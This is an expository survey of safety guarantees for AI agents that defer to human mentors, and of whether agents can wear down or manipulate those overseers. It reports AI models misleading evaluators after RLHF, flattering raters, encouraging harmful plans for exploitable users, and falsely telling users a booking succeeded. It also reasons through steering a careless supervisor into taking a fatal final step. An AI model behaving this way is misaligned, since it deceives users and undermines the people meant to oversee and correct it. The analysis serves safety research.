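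The capability theorem compares the agent, at each step, with the best mentor whose selection probability isn't too small. The shortfall is that mentor's value minus the agent's, both from the agent's current history. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the sum of the *squared* shortfalls over *T* steps is at most of order *T*^(2/3) · ln *T*, so for every ε > 0, the number of steps on which the agent falls short by ε or more grows more slowly than *T*^(2/3+ε). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum of the shortfalls themselves is at most of order *T*^(5/6), ignoring logarithms, which is a weaker bound but still sublinear.

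The proof starts from a standard property of Bayesian prediction. If the true world has prior probability *w*, the agent's squared errors in predicting its own future add up to at most ln(1/*w*), however long the run. At any step where it isn't already in a rollout, mentor *i* may take over with probability *p*ᵢ · *t*^(−1/3). Any error in predicting what would happen under that mentor is therefore also an error in predicting the agent's own future, reduced by this factor. The squared errors about the mentor can then add up to at most about

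ln(1/*w*) · *T*^(2/3) / *p*ᵢ².

An agent with accurate predictions about a mentor won't act in a way it predicts will do worse than that mentor, apart from losses due to interruptions. Handovers caused by a low expected value reduce long-run performance only slightly, because their expected number is at most *L* · ln(1/*w*)/(1 − γ).

The exponent ⅔ balances errors about mentors against time spent in rollouts. If rollouts began with probability *t*^(−*a*), the errors would contribute a term of order *T*^(2*a*) and the rollouts one of order *T*^(1−*a*), again ignoring logarithms. The two are equal when *a* is ⅓, which makes both of order *T*^(2/3).

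The agent becomes self-sufficient slowly. With a discount factor of 0.99, a rollout at step one million lasts about 230 steps, and the agent acts for about 100 steps between rollouts. Mentors are therefore still in charge about 70 per cent of the time, falling to about a quarter at step one billion. The constants in the regret bound are also large. With *L* = 10, two equally likely mentors and a true world with prior probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰, one term alone makes the bound uninformative until about four quadrillion steps.

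Rollouts have an advantage if the mentor reacts to being in charge. In the example of the pharmacist who needs a second consecutive day, even a rollout that began on day 2 would last 11 days, so the program would see the newer treatment. The proof also seems to extend to mentors who remember who chose each action. It already tracks which mentor is in charge and for how long, and it could track this memory in the same way. It would not extend to a mentor with private knowledge of the patients, because such a mentor might do better than any policy based on the record.

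Having several mentors also makes the standard harder to lower. If one pharmacist skips the review because the program has had a faultless month, but a second pharmacist holds it anyway, the program must still come to match the second. But both pharmacists see the same record and may have had the same training, so they may well react the same way. If both skip the review, the standard falls to 0.6, as it did with one mentor.

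In practice, a designer would also need to replace the ideal mixture of world-models with a learned approximation. Suwandi shows that a small error in such a predictor can change whether the agent hands over control when its expected value is close to the threshold. A more cautious threshold can ensure that the agent makes every handover the ideal agent would have made. The predictor also needs enough training on the situations the agent later reaches. If the agent's influence makes its mentors' choices more uniform, later rollouts will cover fewer situations and provide less of that training.

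### Does the agent plan around its mentor's future answers?

All three agents choose their actions as if no mentor would ever take over again. Ebtekar and Cohen state this explicitly about their own agent. The pessimistic agent and Mentee evaluate each policy as if they will carry it out themselves from now on. The pessimistic agent does consider the mentor's future answers when deciding whether to ask, but it calculates as if the mentor will take over immediately and for good. The calculation never includes how the agent's action today affects the mentor's answer next week.

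This removes one motive for manipulation, because an agent that expects no further answers gains nothing by flattering or exhausting its mentor to get more convenient ones. But the agent also has no reason to protect the mentor's judgment. Suppose two ways of recording a dose earn rewards of 0.600 and 0.601, and the second gradually leads the pharmacist to stop reviewing treatments. The agent will choose the second for the extra 0.001, even if losing the review lowers the reward by 0.3 a day, because it doesn't consider the review when it plans.

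The agent may still have a motive to influence its mentor if the mentor also has another role. If the pharmacist also rates the program's doses, and those ratings are the agent's rewards, the pharmacist's reactions are part of the world the agent is trying to predict, so it could learn that flattery raises its ratings. Cohen and Hutter argue informally that enough pessimism would discourage an agent from seizing control of its reward channel, because in at least one plausible world-model, reward would depend on the operators' real satisfaction. They say this doesn't settle the matter. The argument is also weaker against flattery than against a takeover, since a flattered pharmacist may be truly satisfied.

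## Do the guarantees against unprecedented actions cover influence on the mentor?

Cohen and Hutter proved another theorem about their pessimistic agent that doesn't use the mentor as a standard. With high probability, the agent will not cause an event that has never happened before. The proof doesn't depend on how the mentor behaves, so the agent can't undermine the theorem by influencing the mentor. But the theorem allows the mentor to cause such an event. Designers who want to rule that out must add their own assumption, which the agent's influence on the mentor can easily make false.

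### Why a pessimistic agent respects precedent

In this theorem, an event is anything a computer could check from the history and the latest action, within the time and memory limits that Cohen and Hutter set for the agent's world-models. An example is "this action gives a patient more than 10 mg of the new drug". The designers don't have to describe the event or even think of it.

Let μ be the true world-model, and let μ_E be a rival that makes the same predictions until the event E happens, then predicts zero reward forever. No evidence before E can distinguish the two, so the ratio of μ_E's probability to μ's stays at its initial value, *c*_E. If E takes about ten extra bits to describe and the agent's prior halves with each bit, *c*_E is about 1/1,000.

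If the agent is pessimistic enough to take μ_E into account, any action that causes E has a worst-case value of zero. The agent prefers any action with a positive worst-case value, and if there is none, it asks the mentor. It does not cause E itself in either case.

The agent can leave μ_E out only if that model's probability falls to 1 − β or lower, where β is the share of its belief that the agent must cover. Because of the fixed ratio, the probability of the true model would have to become very low too. The reciprocal of that probability is a martingale, so the chance that it ever grows *k*-fold is at most 1/*k*. (Otherwise a gambler could make money on average by buying a fair bet and selling it once its price had risen *k*-fold.) If *w*(μ) is the true model's prior probability, it follows that

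P(the agent is never the first to cause E) ≥ 1 − (1 − β) / (*c*_E · *w*(μ)).

If *w*(μ) = 0.01, *c*_E = 0.001 and β = 0.95, the bound is far below zero and guarantees nothing. A 99 per cent guarantee requires β = 0.9999999, and then a world-model with a probability of just over one in ten million is enough to block a plan. Cohen and Hutter suggest a long initial period with the mentor in charge, which could bring the true model's probability close to 1. β = 0.99999 would then be enough. Further experience wouldn't lower the required β, because nothing that happens before E can raise *c*_E. Cohen and Hutter's online introduction to the design leaves open how useful the agent would be at the level of pessimism that safety requires.

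### A penalty large enough to deter novelty

Ebtekar and Cohen obtain a similar result with no worst-case rule and no probability of failure. For this theorem, their agent, Golden Handcuffs, has beliefs that cover every computable world, giving more weight to those with shorter programs. These include worlds that behave normally until a short program detects some event, and from then on always give a reward of −*L*, the lowest the agent considers possible.

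Let *q* be the share of the agent's belief in worlds where E has this effect. Just after E, the agent's expected value is at most

(1 − *q*) · 1 + *q* · (−*L*) = 1 − *q*(*L* + 1),

which falls to −1, the level at which a mentor takes over, once *L* + 1 reaches 2/*q*. If the shortest program that recognizes E has *K*(E) bits, *q* is at least about 2^(−*K*(E)) when E first happens. Ebtekar and Cohen conclude that the agent never causes E before a mentor does if

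*L* ≥ 2^(*K*(E) + *C*),

where *C* is a constant that doesn't depend on the event.

If *K*(E) + *C* is 20, *L* must be about a million, and each additional bit doubles *L*. The performance guarantee bounds the agent's squared shortfalls, but the bound includes the term 6(*L* + 1)² · *T*^(2/3). With *L* at a million, the bound is uninformative for any run shorter than about 2 × 10³⁸ steps.

The protection also fades as an event becomes familiar. The agent can cause E for the *n*th time only if

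*n* · (log₂(*n* + 1))² > *L* / 2^(*K*(E) + *C*).

With *L* at 1,000 times the minimum, this rules out the first 36 occurrences but not the 37th. Earlier occurrences count no matter who caused them, so once a mentor has caused the event a few dozen times, the guarantee no longer rules out the agent causing it.

### The mentor can still take the last step

Neither proof needs a fixed mentor. The martingale argument holds however the actions are chosen, provided the next observation depends only on the recorded history and the latest action. The mentor may be tired, flattered or hostile. It may also react to being asked, which can break Cohen and Hutter's performance theorem. A mentor with private knowledge of the patients is still a problem, as it is for the performance theorem. Ebtekar and Cohen's argument requires even less, since their calculation applies to any history.

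The mentor's behavior matters only for the further conclusion that the event will never happen. Cohen and Hutter draw this conclusion for mentors we trust not to cause the event. They justify this trust by arguing that a complicated failure is hard to cause by accident, even for a mentor who wouldn't recognize it. But this argument applies only to a mentor who starts from situations the mentor created. An agent could take every step towards the failure except the last and then ask for help. Ebtekar and Cohen's caveat about mentors who inherit the actions of other policies applies to this case.

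This can happen even if the agent has no influence on the mentor, as Cohen and Hutter's example of a coin-tossing mentor shows. Suppose an observer starts out undecided between a fair coin and one slightly biased towards heads, and let E be the event that the observer ever becomes 99 per cent sure of the bias. If the mentor made every choice, the probability of E would be at most 1 in 99. When the pessimistic agent makes most of the choices, E is certain to happen if the bias is small enough, because heads earns more and the agent chooses it too often.

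But the precedent theorem also applies to E, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably won't choose the decisive heads itself. Cohen and Hutter don't combine the two results, but together they imply that the *mentor* almost certainly makes the decisive choice. The agent brings the observer to within one toss of 99 per cent and stops there. Eventually it asks the mentor, whose coin comes up heads.

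If the mentor also reacts to the agent, the last step can be much worse than an unlucky toss. Suppose the event is a fatal dose, and a year of faultless suggestions has made the pharmacist careless. The program won't give the dose itself, so it asks the pharmacist, who gives it. The patient dies, but the theorem hasn't been violated. The program also wouldn't have tried to avoid this situation, because it plans as if the mentor will never act again.

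### Can corrupting the mentor be the forbidden event?

A designer might try to apply the theorem to the corruption itself. The definition of an event is broad enough to allow this, since it can refer to likely consequences. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) uses the same notion and gives the example of an action that will probably cause an email to reach the White House. "This action will probably make the pharmacist stop checking" also qualifies as an event, if a computer could work it out from the record.

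The idea works well for a sudden act. Suppose the program has never paid anyone, and a payment would make the pharmacist approve everything. The payment is unprecedented and easy to describe, and the pharmacist wouldn't make it when asked to choose a dose, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never make it either. Cohen and Hutter also prove that, with the same probability, an unprecedented event can't be a useful means to anything else by the agent's own pessimistic estimate, so the agent has no motive to make the payment.

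Other kinds of influence are harder to forbid.

| What changes the pharmacist | Has it happened before? | Who takes the decisive action? | Does the theorem prevent it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A first payment | No | The program | Yes, with enough pessimism or a large enough *L* |
| The hundredth routine dose in a row without incident | No | The program or the pharmacist | No, because the pharmacist gives the dose if asked |
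| One more flattering message | Yes, many times | The program | Hardly, because the protection has faded |
| A year without questions | The record doesn't show it | Nobody | No |

The hundredth dose is new and simple to describe, so a very pessimistic program might refuse to give it. It must then ask or choose something else. If it asks, the pharmacist gives the usual dose and becomes careless, just as if the program had given it. If it chooses something else, a patient gets worse treatment, even though the program has no more reason to avoid this milestone than its thousandth patient or its first leap day. Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge that their agent can't distinguish good novelties from bad ones.

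A better choice of event might be "the first action after which the pharmacist is more likely than not to skip a check". This covers every way the pharmacist could become careless, however gradual. But a program that recognizes the event has to predict the pharmacist from the record, which is possible only if the pharmacist follows a computable rule fixed by history. Describing the event therefore requires the fixed-mentor assumption again. The description is also long. If a model of the pharmacist takes 1,000 bits, *L* must be at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰¹. Even then, the pharmacist might be the one who takes the small step over the threshold.

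Flattery falls outside the guarantees for a different reason. If the program's first messages to the pharmacist were polite and slightly flattering, and nothing bad followed, flattery already has many precedents. A message more flattering than any before it might count as new, but the program could avoid sending one and still have a large effect on the pharmacist over a year.

A year without questions can't be an event in these theorems at all, because neither agent's history records who chose each action.

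Golden Handcuffs has one more safeguard, but it works badly here. When a simple catastrophic event happens for the first time, whatever the cause, the agent immediately hands control to a mentor, who can shut it down. If the event is that a visitor has bribed the pharmacist who serves as mentor, the agent may hand control to that same pharmacist. A second mentor would help only if the agent called that one instead, but the agent's emergency rule lets it call any available mentor.

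### Actions the mentor would never take

One corollary of the precedent theorem doesn't require trusting the mentor not to take the last step that causes an event. Let E be the event that someone takes an action to which the mentor's rule gives zero probability. By definition, the mentor can't cause E. So the probability that the agent ever takes such an action goes to zero as β approaches 1, provided a computer could check for E within the usual limits.

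This protects the mentor in the careful/shortcut example. The shortcut starts with zero probability, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably won't take it, and the mentor stays careful.

The corollary protects only against actions the mentor would never take. Suppose a ward stocks ten drugs and the pharmacist would only ever use two of them for a certain condition. The corollary then rules out the other eight. But if the pharmacist misreads one label in a million, so that any drug might be given, it rules out none. It also doesn't limit how often an action is taken, so the program could give a drug every day even if the pharmacist would give it only once in a lifetime, by accident.

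Influence can widen the range of actions the mentor might take during the run, because the corollary uses the mentor's probabilities at the current history. Once a careless pharmacist has a 1 in 10,000 chance of giving a fatal dose, that dose no longer counts as one the pharmacist would never give. Extra mentors also widen the range, because Ebtekar and Cohen's version, which assumes that the mentors' rules have short programs, forbids only actions that *every* mentor would certainly avoid. Adding a second pharmacist therefore makes the safety standard easier to meet, even though it makes the performance standard harder to lower.

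### Imitation compares the whole run

A guarantee that also limited how often an agent takes each action would be more useful, and an agent that imitates its mentor can have one. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes an imitator that keeps a list of possible rules for how the mentor (the "demonstrator" in the paper) acts. At each step, it considers the most probable rules and gives each action the *lowest* probability that any of them gives it. The remaining probability is its chance of asking for help. For example, if one rule chooses drug *a* with probability 0.9 and drug *b* with 0.1, and another chooses them with 0.6 and 0.4, the imitator chooses *a* with probability 0.6 and *b* with 0.1, and asks for help with probability 0.3.

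A parameter α determines how improbable a rule has to be before the imitator ignores it. If the true rule has prior probability *w*, the imitator takes it into account throughout the run with probability at least 1 − α/*w*. As long as it does, its own probability for an action is never higher than the demonstrator's. Asking can add to this, because the demonstrator might then choose the same action. If θ is the probability of asking at history *h*, the total probability of action *a* is at most

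(1 + θ) · π(*a* | *h*),

where π is the demonstrator's rule.

Multiplying these factors over the run limits how much more likely any history can be than if the demonstrator had acted from the start. If the imitator asks with probability 1 per cent at each of 100 steps, no history becomes more than 1.01¹⁰⁰ ≈ 2.7 times as likely. The bound therefore compares the imitator's run with a separate one in which the demonstrator always acts, as in policy regret, and it includes any damage to the demonstrator.

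The demonstrator may react to past actions, because both runs apply the same rule to the same history. With *w* = 1/1,000 and α = 1/100,000, the imitator has at least a 99 per cent chance of never taking the first shortcut in the careful/shortcut example. No agent that rarely asks can handle the mentor with a secret sensitive step. This result is consistent with that, because an imitator that considered every such mentor possible would give the true one a tiny prior probability and would have to ask at nearly every step.

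The bound is much weaker for events that the demonstrator might cause. Let

*s* = *A* · (24/*w* + 12) / α³,

where *A* is the number of actions. Cohen and colleagues prove that the cubes of the asking probabilities add up to at most *s* on average, however long the run. The average number of queries in *t* steps is then at most of order *t*^(2/3). Their proof also shows that if an event has probability *p* in the imitator's run, leaving aside runs in which the imitator ignores the true rule, its probability with the demonstrator in charge throughout must be at least

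*p* · exp(−(*t*² · *s* / *p*)^(1/3)).

Even under favorable assumptions, this bound allows almost anything. With two actions, *w* = ½, α = 0.005 and 1,000 steps, an event with probability e^(−99,000) under the demonstrator could be certain under the imitator without violating the bound. In practice, the theorem is useful for events that the demonstrator would *never* cause. It rules these out completely unless the imitator has dropped the true rule.

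The imitator did better than this in a simulation of a travel agency with three demanding clients, who would quit if their restaurant recommendations no longer looked like the demonstrator's. The imitator began with about half a million possible rules. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps, it asked for help about 487 times per run (1.5 per cent of steps), and no client quit. But this demonstrator's choices depended only on which client was asking, so the simulation didn't test what happens when a demonstrator reacts.

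The comparison with a separate run also requires what Cohen and colleagues call fairness, which means that neither the demonstrator nor the environment may react to who chose an action. They point out that events can't unfold in the same way if the world treats the imitator's actions differently from the demonstrator's. Fairness excludes a pharmacist who loses skill through lack of practice, since one who chose every dose would have kept it. It also excludes a pharmacist who checks less because a program has been doing well. A pharmacist who becomes complacent after a hundred uneventful doses, no matter who chose them, satisfies the condition but would also have become complacent without the program, so the theorem treats the decline as normal.

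If the demonstrator reacts to being asked, this imitator's choices still converge to the demonstrator's along the imitator's own history, because that history records every query. But the theory's comparison with the demonstrator acting alone no longer holds.

### How far may a reward-seeking agent stray from its mentor?

An imitator does no better than its demonstrator, so Cohen, Bengio and colleagues consider agents that maximize reward but have to stay close to a trusted policy. They measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that the agent and the trusted policy give to the agent's actions. If the trusted policy takes an action with probability *p*, an agent that is certain to take it adds ln(1/*p*) to the divergence, in units called nats. A limit of 10 nats allows one action that the trusted policy would take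 once in 22,000 times. Developers commonly limit this divergence when they train language models by reinforcement learning.

In practice, the agent has only a learned model of the trusted policy. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues prove that even an ideal Bayesian model gives little protection once something new happens. For every possible rule for the human's behavior, there is a slightly longer rule that agrees with it until some simple event E and maximizes reward afterwards. Both rules fit the data from before E equally well, so the model has to give the second one some weight. The agent can then follow the second rule after E, with a penalty that depends mainly on the length of the descriptions of E and of the goal. Extra training data helps very little, because there will still be simple events that have never happened.

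The argument is almost the same as the proof that pessimistic agents are safe. Cohen and Hutter's agent can't rule out a world in which E is fatal, so it avoids E. The reward-maximizing agent's model of the human can't rule out reckless behavior after E, and the agent can exploit this.

To look for a similar effect in practice, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues trained agents to play a teacher in conversation with a student, using Mixtral, an open-weight language model, as both the student and the base policy. The reward was the positive sentiment of the student's replies. With a budget of 20 nats per conversation, the teacher learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned 0.5. The agent used most of the budget when it switched to silence at the beginning, and staying silent then used little more. Another language model judged the original model's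 conversations better in 89 per cent of comparisons. The experiment shows how a small budget can allow a lasting change in behavior, but it doesn't confirm the whole theory, since the simplicity of silence doesn't come from maximizing reward.

Their remedy is to replace the Bayesian model with the cautious imitator that asks for help. With high probability, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the real demonstrator does, so a policy within budget *b* of the imitator is also within budget *b* of the demonstrator. Any policy that might take an action the demonstrator would never take exceeds every finite budget. Nobody yet knows how to approximate this imitator well in a large model, and Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to endorse using a group of ordinary models instead where catastrophes are possible.

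This bound measures divergence from a given history onwards, so the comparison depends on when the accounting starts. If a single budget covers the whole deployment, the bound compares the agent with a demonstrator who is in charge from the first day. If the agent gets a new budget every week, each comparison starts from that week's history, including whatever the agent has already done to the demonstrator.

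Even a single budget may not be enough to protect a mentor who reacts. Suppose the mentor in the careful/shortcut example takes the shortcut by mistake once in 1,000 steps, and always takes it after anyone has taken it once. An agent whose reward favors the shortcut can take it at the first step by using ln 1,000 (about 6.9) nats of its budget. Later shortcuts use none of the budget, because the mentor would now take them too. Only a smaller budget would prevent this, but even with 1 nat, an agent could raise the probability of a one-in-a-million event to nearly 10 per cent.

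## Do human supervisors change in response to the AI systems they oversee?

Studies of doctors, programmers and paid evaluators suggest that real supervisors change too, though usually less than the invented mentor who sees the shortcut once and takes it forever after. The causes of these changes are hard to separate.

None of these studies tests an agent covered by the theorems. The medical software marks suspicious spots on a screen and never asks for advice. Coding agents ask permission for actions they have already chosen, whereas a mentor in the theorems supplies the action. The language models in the feedback experiments learn to maximize their evaluators' ratings, which an agent in the theorems would do only if its mentor also provided the rewards.

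### Doctors found fewer growths after working with AI

Evidence about loss of practice comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres that introduced detection software in late 2021. From then on, the examination date determined whether the software was on.

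They compared 795 examinations from the three months before the software arrived with 648 unaided examinations from the three months after. The share in which the doctor found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the drop runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and adjusting for the patients' age and sex made little difference. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination did not change.

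Each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies before the software arrived, and afterward they still did nearly half of their examinations without it. Three months of this seems too short for them to have lost their skill. Budzyń and colleagues suspect over-reliance, which could leave a doctor less motivated and less focused when the software is off. That would be a change of habit, which might be easier to reverse than a loss of skill.

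The drop may also have nothing to do with AI. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, so the centres could take more patients from the waiting list, and examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have hurried, and the study has no data on how long they took to withdraw the endoscope. The patients may also have been different. With the software on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of examinations, still below the earlier unaided rate, although chance could explain the difference. If the difference is real and the software helps at all, either the doctors had become worse even with its help or the later patients had fewer adenomas to find.

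Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a reply with the same title, accept the result but call it "skill reallocation". A doctor who can rely on the software to spot growths may spend less effort on watching every frame and more on exposing the whole bowel wall or deciding what to do next. They consider this unsafe only if hospitals let unaided skills lapse. Under the theorems, a mentor who has reallocated effort has still changed, because they now respond differently to the same image.

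Budzyń and colleagues replied that their study was meant to generate hypotheses and that researchers still need to find out whether the effect is real. A colonoscopy study by Okumura and colleagues may point the opposite way. The commentary *Long-term learning and not deskilling* describes it as a reassuring signal. A decline in skill through lack of practice is plausible but so far unproven.

### Users of coding agents approve more and check less

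The evidence on frequent questions is stronger. Many coding agents, which write and run software on a user's computer, ask for approval before they run a command or change a file. A busy user may get hundreds of these requests a day.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers who knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

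If the earlier requests caused this decline, they made the testers less than a third as likely to catch the command. But about 83 per cent missed it even early on, so fatigue within the session explains only a small part of the failure. The testers may already have had a habit of clicking through requests, or cared less because the code wasn't theirs. Anthropic doesn't report whether it chose the timing of the dangerous command at random. If it didn't, the testers who saw it late may have been the ones who clicked fastest. Anthropic also had an interest in these results, since it used them to justify replacing most requests with an automated check, which blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

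How an agent asks seems to matter, as well as how often. Claude Code's users approve 97 per cent of permission requests but reject 39 per cent of the plans it presents. Plans may contain more to object to, but the difference suggests that these users don't approve everything by reflex.

Supervisors' habits also shift over months. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, compared with over 40 per cent among those with about 750 sessions. These figures compare users at different stages, on accounts less than five months old. Someone who reached 750 sessions in that time averaged about five a day, and such heavy users may have been readier to trust the agent from the start.

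More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of its turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. Anthropic concludes that these users have switched from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. That is a reasonable reading, but it doesn't restore a guarantee that relies on answers to the agent's questions. A user who approves every request without reading it is useless as a mentor, even if they now supervise better in another respect by watching the work closely.

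Programmers describe the same change in themselves. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners for *Let the Agent Do It?* and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permissions. About a third said they had become less careful with requests over time, and a fifth said they approved by default. However, 77 per cent said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. If these self-reports are accurate, programmers have become less careful mainly with requests that look routine, where a hidden sensitive step would be easiest to miss.

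Some approval failures involve no change in the supervisor. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) attributes 105 of 290 reports partly to problems with user review. Automatic approval was a factor in 80 of them, and uninformative requests in 31. For example, a request to run a script called setup.py looks harmless, but the script could contain anything. Even a fresh and attentive user could approve it by mistake, so a high error rate alone doesn't show that an agent has worn its supervisor down.

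Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, consider the objection that users will learn when to trust agents, as they did with search engines. They reply that a search engine only returns results to evaluate, whereas an agent asks people to authorize actions in the middle of a plan. They also doubt that people can adapt as fast as agents improve. They argue these points without measuring them, and the rise in interruptions counts somewhat against their view. But their summary, "oversight degrades the overseer", fits the experiment with planted commands.

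A mentor in the theorems might be influenced less than these users. People tend to agree with a suggestion they see before forming their own view, but a pharmacist who has to write down a dose can't simply click "approve". The pharmacist could still copy yesterday's dose, and the agents in the theorems ask for help most often at the beginning, when they have learned the least.

### Models learned to exploit their evaluators

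An agent can make its supervisor's answers worse without changing the supervisor, by creating situations that the supervisor misjudges. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reported an effect of this kind. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model to produce outputs that people rate highly, usually with a second model rating the outputs in place of people. After the model was trained, 35 evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer about a long passage, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program.

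The evaluators' approval rate was 6 to 14 percentage points higher for the trained models' outputs, though these were barely more correct. In one setting, the share of wrong answers they accepted rose from 41 to 65 per cent. But each evaluator saw a question only once and didn't know which model had answered it, so there is little reason to think their way of judging changed. They resembled a mentor whose responses are fixed by the state, and training led the models to states where that mentor makes mistakes.

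Later work has weakened this result. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the model providing the rewards in the original experiment never saw the passage. The model in training saw so little of it that 86 to 88 per cent of questions were impossible to answer, so it could hardly learn to answer correctly, though it could still learn to sound correct. They reran one setting with full passages and a newer model, and accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent with no sign of the model learning to mislead.

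The critics did not repeat the study with human evaluators, and they accept that training on human feedback gives models an incentive to mislead. An online version of their critique, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, includes a reply from the original team, which defends the missing passages as a realistic model of people with no time to read. The critics also said they would be somewhat surprised if the flaws explained most of the effect on programs, so the finding on programs may still hold.

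*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study that Carroll co-led, found a more selective kind of exploitation in language models trained on ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users asked a model acting as a therapist for support with harmful plans, such as taking drugs, but only some of them rewarded encouragement. Even when the users who did made up only 2 per cent of the population, the model learned to recognize them from descriptions of their character. It encouraged them and gave everyone else proper advice. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language did not detect the difference.

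Filtering out harmful conversations helped in some settings but had a side effect in another. A booking assistant whose booking tool always failed had learned to tell users that their booking had succeeded. With the filter, it learned to talk them out of the trip instead.

Only one of the settings includes an influenced mentor in the full sense. An undecided user asks whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and the model's advice affects the choice. If the user goes ahead, the simulation gives them a good experience, which raises their later ratings. The model learned to play down the risks. Williams and colleagues call this setup unrealistic, and the conversations lasted only two turns. The result shows that a model can learn to exploit this influence where it exists, but not that real people respond this way.

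Some evidence comes from real users. Mitchell and colleagues cite an analysis of conversations with Claude in which some users' beliefs, values or actions became less aligned with reality, yet the users rated those conversations favorably. They also warn of a feedback loop. If developers train an agent on approvals from tired users, the agent may learn to write confident, easily skimmed summaries, which would make users' next approvals even less careful. Nobody has yet shown the whole loop in a deployed system.

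### Which changes last, and which can the agent see?

How to repair the guarantees depends on whether a change in the supervisor fades, whether it is gradual, and whether the agent can detect it. The studies only partly answer these questions.

| Change | Temporary or lasting? | Smooth or sudden? | Visible to the agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors find fewer adenomas unaided | Unknown, because nobody tested them after a longer period without AI | Unknown, because the study compares two averages | Mostly hidden, because a missed adenoma leaves no record |
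| Users check requests less carefully as a session goes on | Probably temporary, but nobody tested them after a rest | Apparently gradual | The number of requests is visible, but the user's attention is not |
| Users switch to automatic approval | Lasting, until the user switches back | Gradual across all users, but sudden for each one | Visible, if the agent can read the setting |
| Models find answers or users that are easy to exploit | Lasts as long as the model behaves this way | The models' behavior got worse over several rounds of training | The model can use the cues, but standard tests miss them |

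Automatic approval becomes steadily more common as users gain experience, and twice as many sessions use it among experienced users as among new ones. But a single mentor changes abruptly, because each user turns it on by changing a setting. The user rejects some dangerous commands before the change and none afterwards. Liu and colleagues' condition on fading influence rules out such a jump.

Attention is hard to measure because careless and careful approvals look the same in the record. Mitchell and colleagues suggest tracking response times, which might reveal carelessness. In Anthropic's experiment, the decline in attention was detectable only because the experimenters had planted commands that any attentive user should have rejected. Nearly all the ordinary requests were harmless, so attentive and careless users alike would have approved almost all of them.

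Even a decline that leaves traces may take a long time to detect. Suppose an agent knew that a doctor used to find adenomas in 28.4 per cent of examinations and wanted to check for a drop of 6 percentage points. Over 100 unaided examinations, chance typically moves the rate by about 4.5 points, so the agent could not tell a real decline from bad luck. The 19 doctors in the Polish study averaged only 34 unaided examinations each after the software arrived, which Budzyń and colleagues considered too few to judge any one doctor. An agent that asks for help less and less often would have the same problem, and its mentor could decline unnoticed for longer and longer.

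## Can the proofs be repaired by treating the mentor as part of the environment?

A mentor's decline would be easier to deal with if the agent could see it. The mentor's *condition* is everything about them that affects their answers, such as their trust in the agent, their skill and their beliefs. Suppose a designer adds this condition to the state. A pharmacist who handles the same chart differently when alert than when complacent then follows a single rule, because the two situations are different states.

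### How a larger state restores a fixed rule

Treating the mentor as part of the environment means replacing the old state *s* with the pair *z* = (*s*, *m*), where *m* is the mentor's condition. The mentor's answer is then a fixed function ρ(*z*), and a fixed rule P(*z*′ | *z*, *a*) gives the probability of each next pair after action *a*. An action can change *m* as well as *s*, so P now includes the agent's influence on the mentor. Plaut and colleagues don't discuss this construction in their paper on earning reward, but their definitions allow it.

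In the careful/shortcut example, *m* needs only two values, 0 while the mentor is careful and 1 once anyone has taken the shortcut. If the mentor acts alone, *m* stays at 0, but if an agent takes the shortcut at step 1 and then copies the mentor, *m* is 1 for the other 999 steps. The reward theorem compares separate runs, so this agent's regret is the full 400. Only 0.4 of this arises because the agent departed from the mentor's choice at step 1. The remaining 399.6 is state-based regret, because the agent has put itself in a worse state, where the mentor is careless.

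The proof also limits the chance that the agent spoils the mentor. Its safety bound allows the payoff to be defined as the probability that the mentor is still careful in the next state. The careful action keeps this probability at 1 and the shortcut reduces it to 0, so the first shortcut has a shortfall of 1, even if it harms no patient. The expected total shortfall goes to zero as runs get longer, so the agent's chance of ever spoiling a mentor who would have stayed careful acting alone also goes to zero.

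A larger state can change the agent's behavior too. Suppose a pharmacist always re-checks every prescription after five uneventful days, to stay alert. A program that sees only charts can't tell the sixth day from the fifth, so it carries on without asking. If it also sees the number of uneventful days, it can recognize the sixth as unfamiliar, ask, and learn to schedule the re-check.

The repair doesn't cover every kind of influence on the mentor. In the reward theorem, the next state can depend on the present state and the action, but not on who chose the action or whether the agent asked. That excludes a mentor who tires of questions or loses practice. The theorem on avoiding catastrophe allows the next state to depend on earlier queries, so it can include a tired mentor, but the agent's performance is scored only along the agent's own path. Kosoy's formal state has an entry for what the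 advisor did at the last step, if anything, but the next state doesn't depend on that entry.

### The agent has to see the mentor's condition

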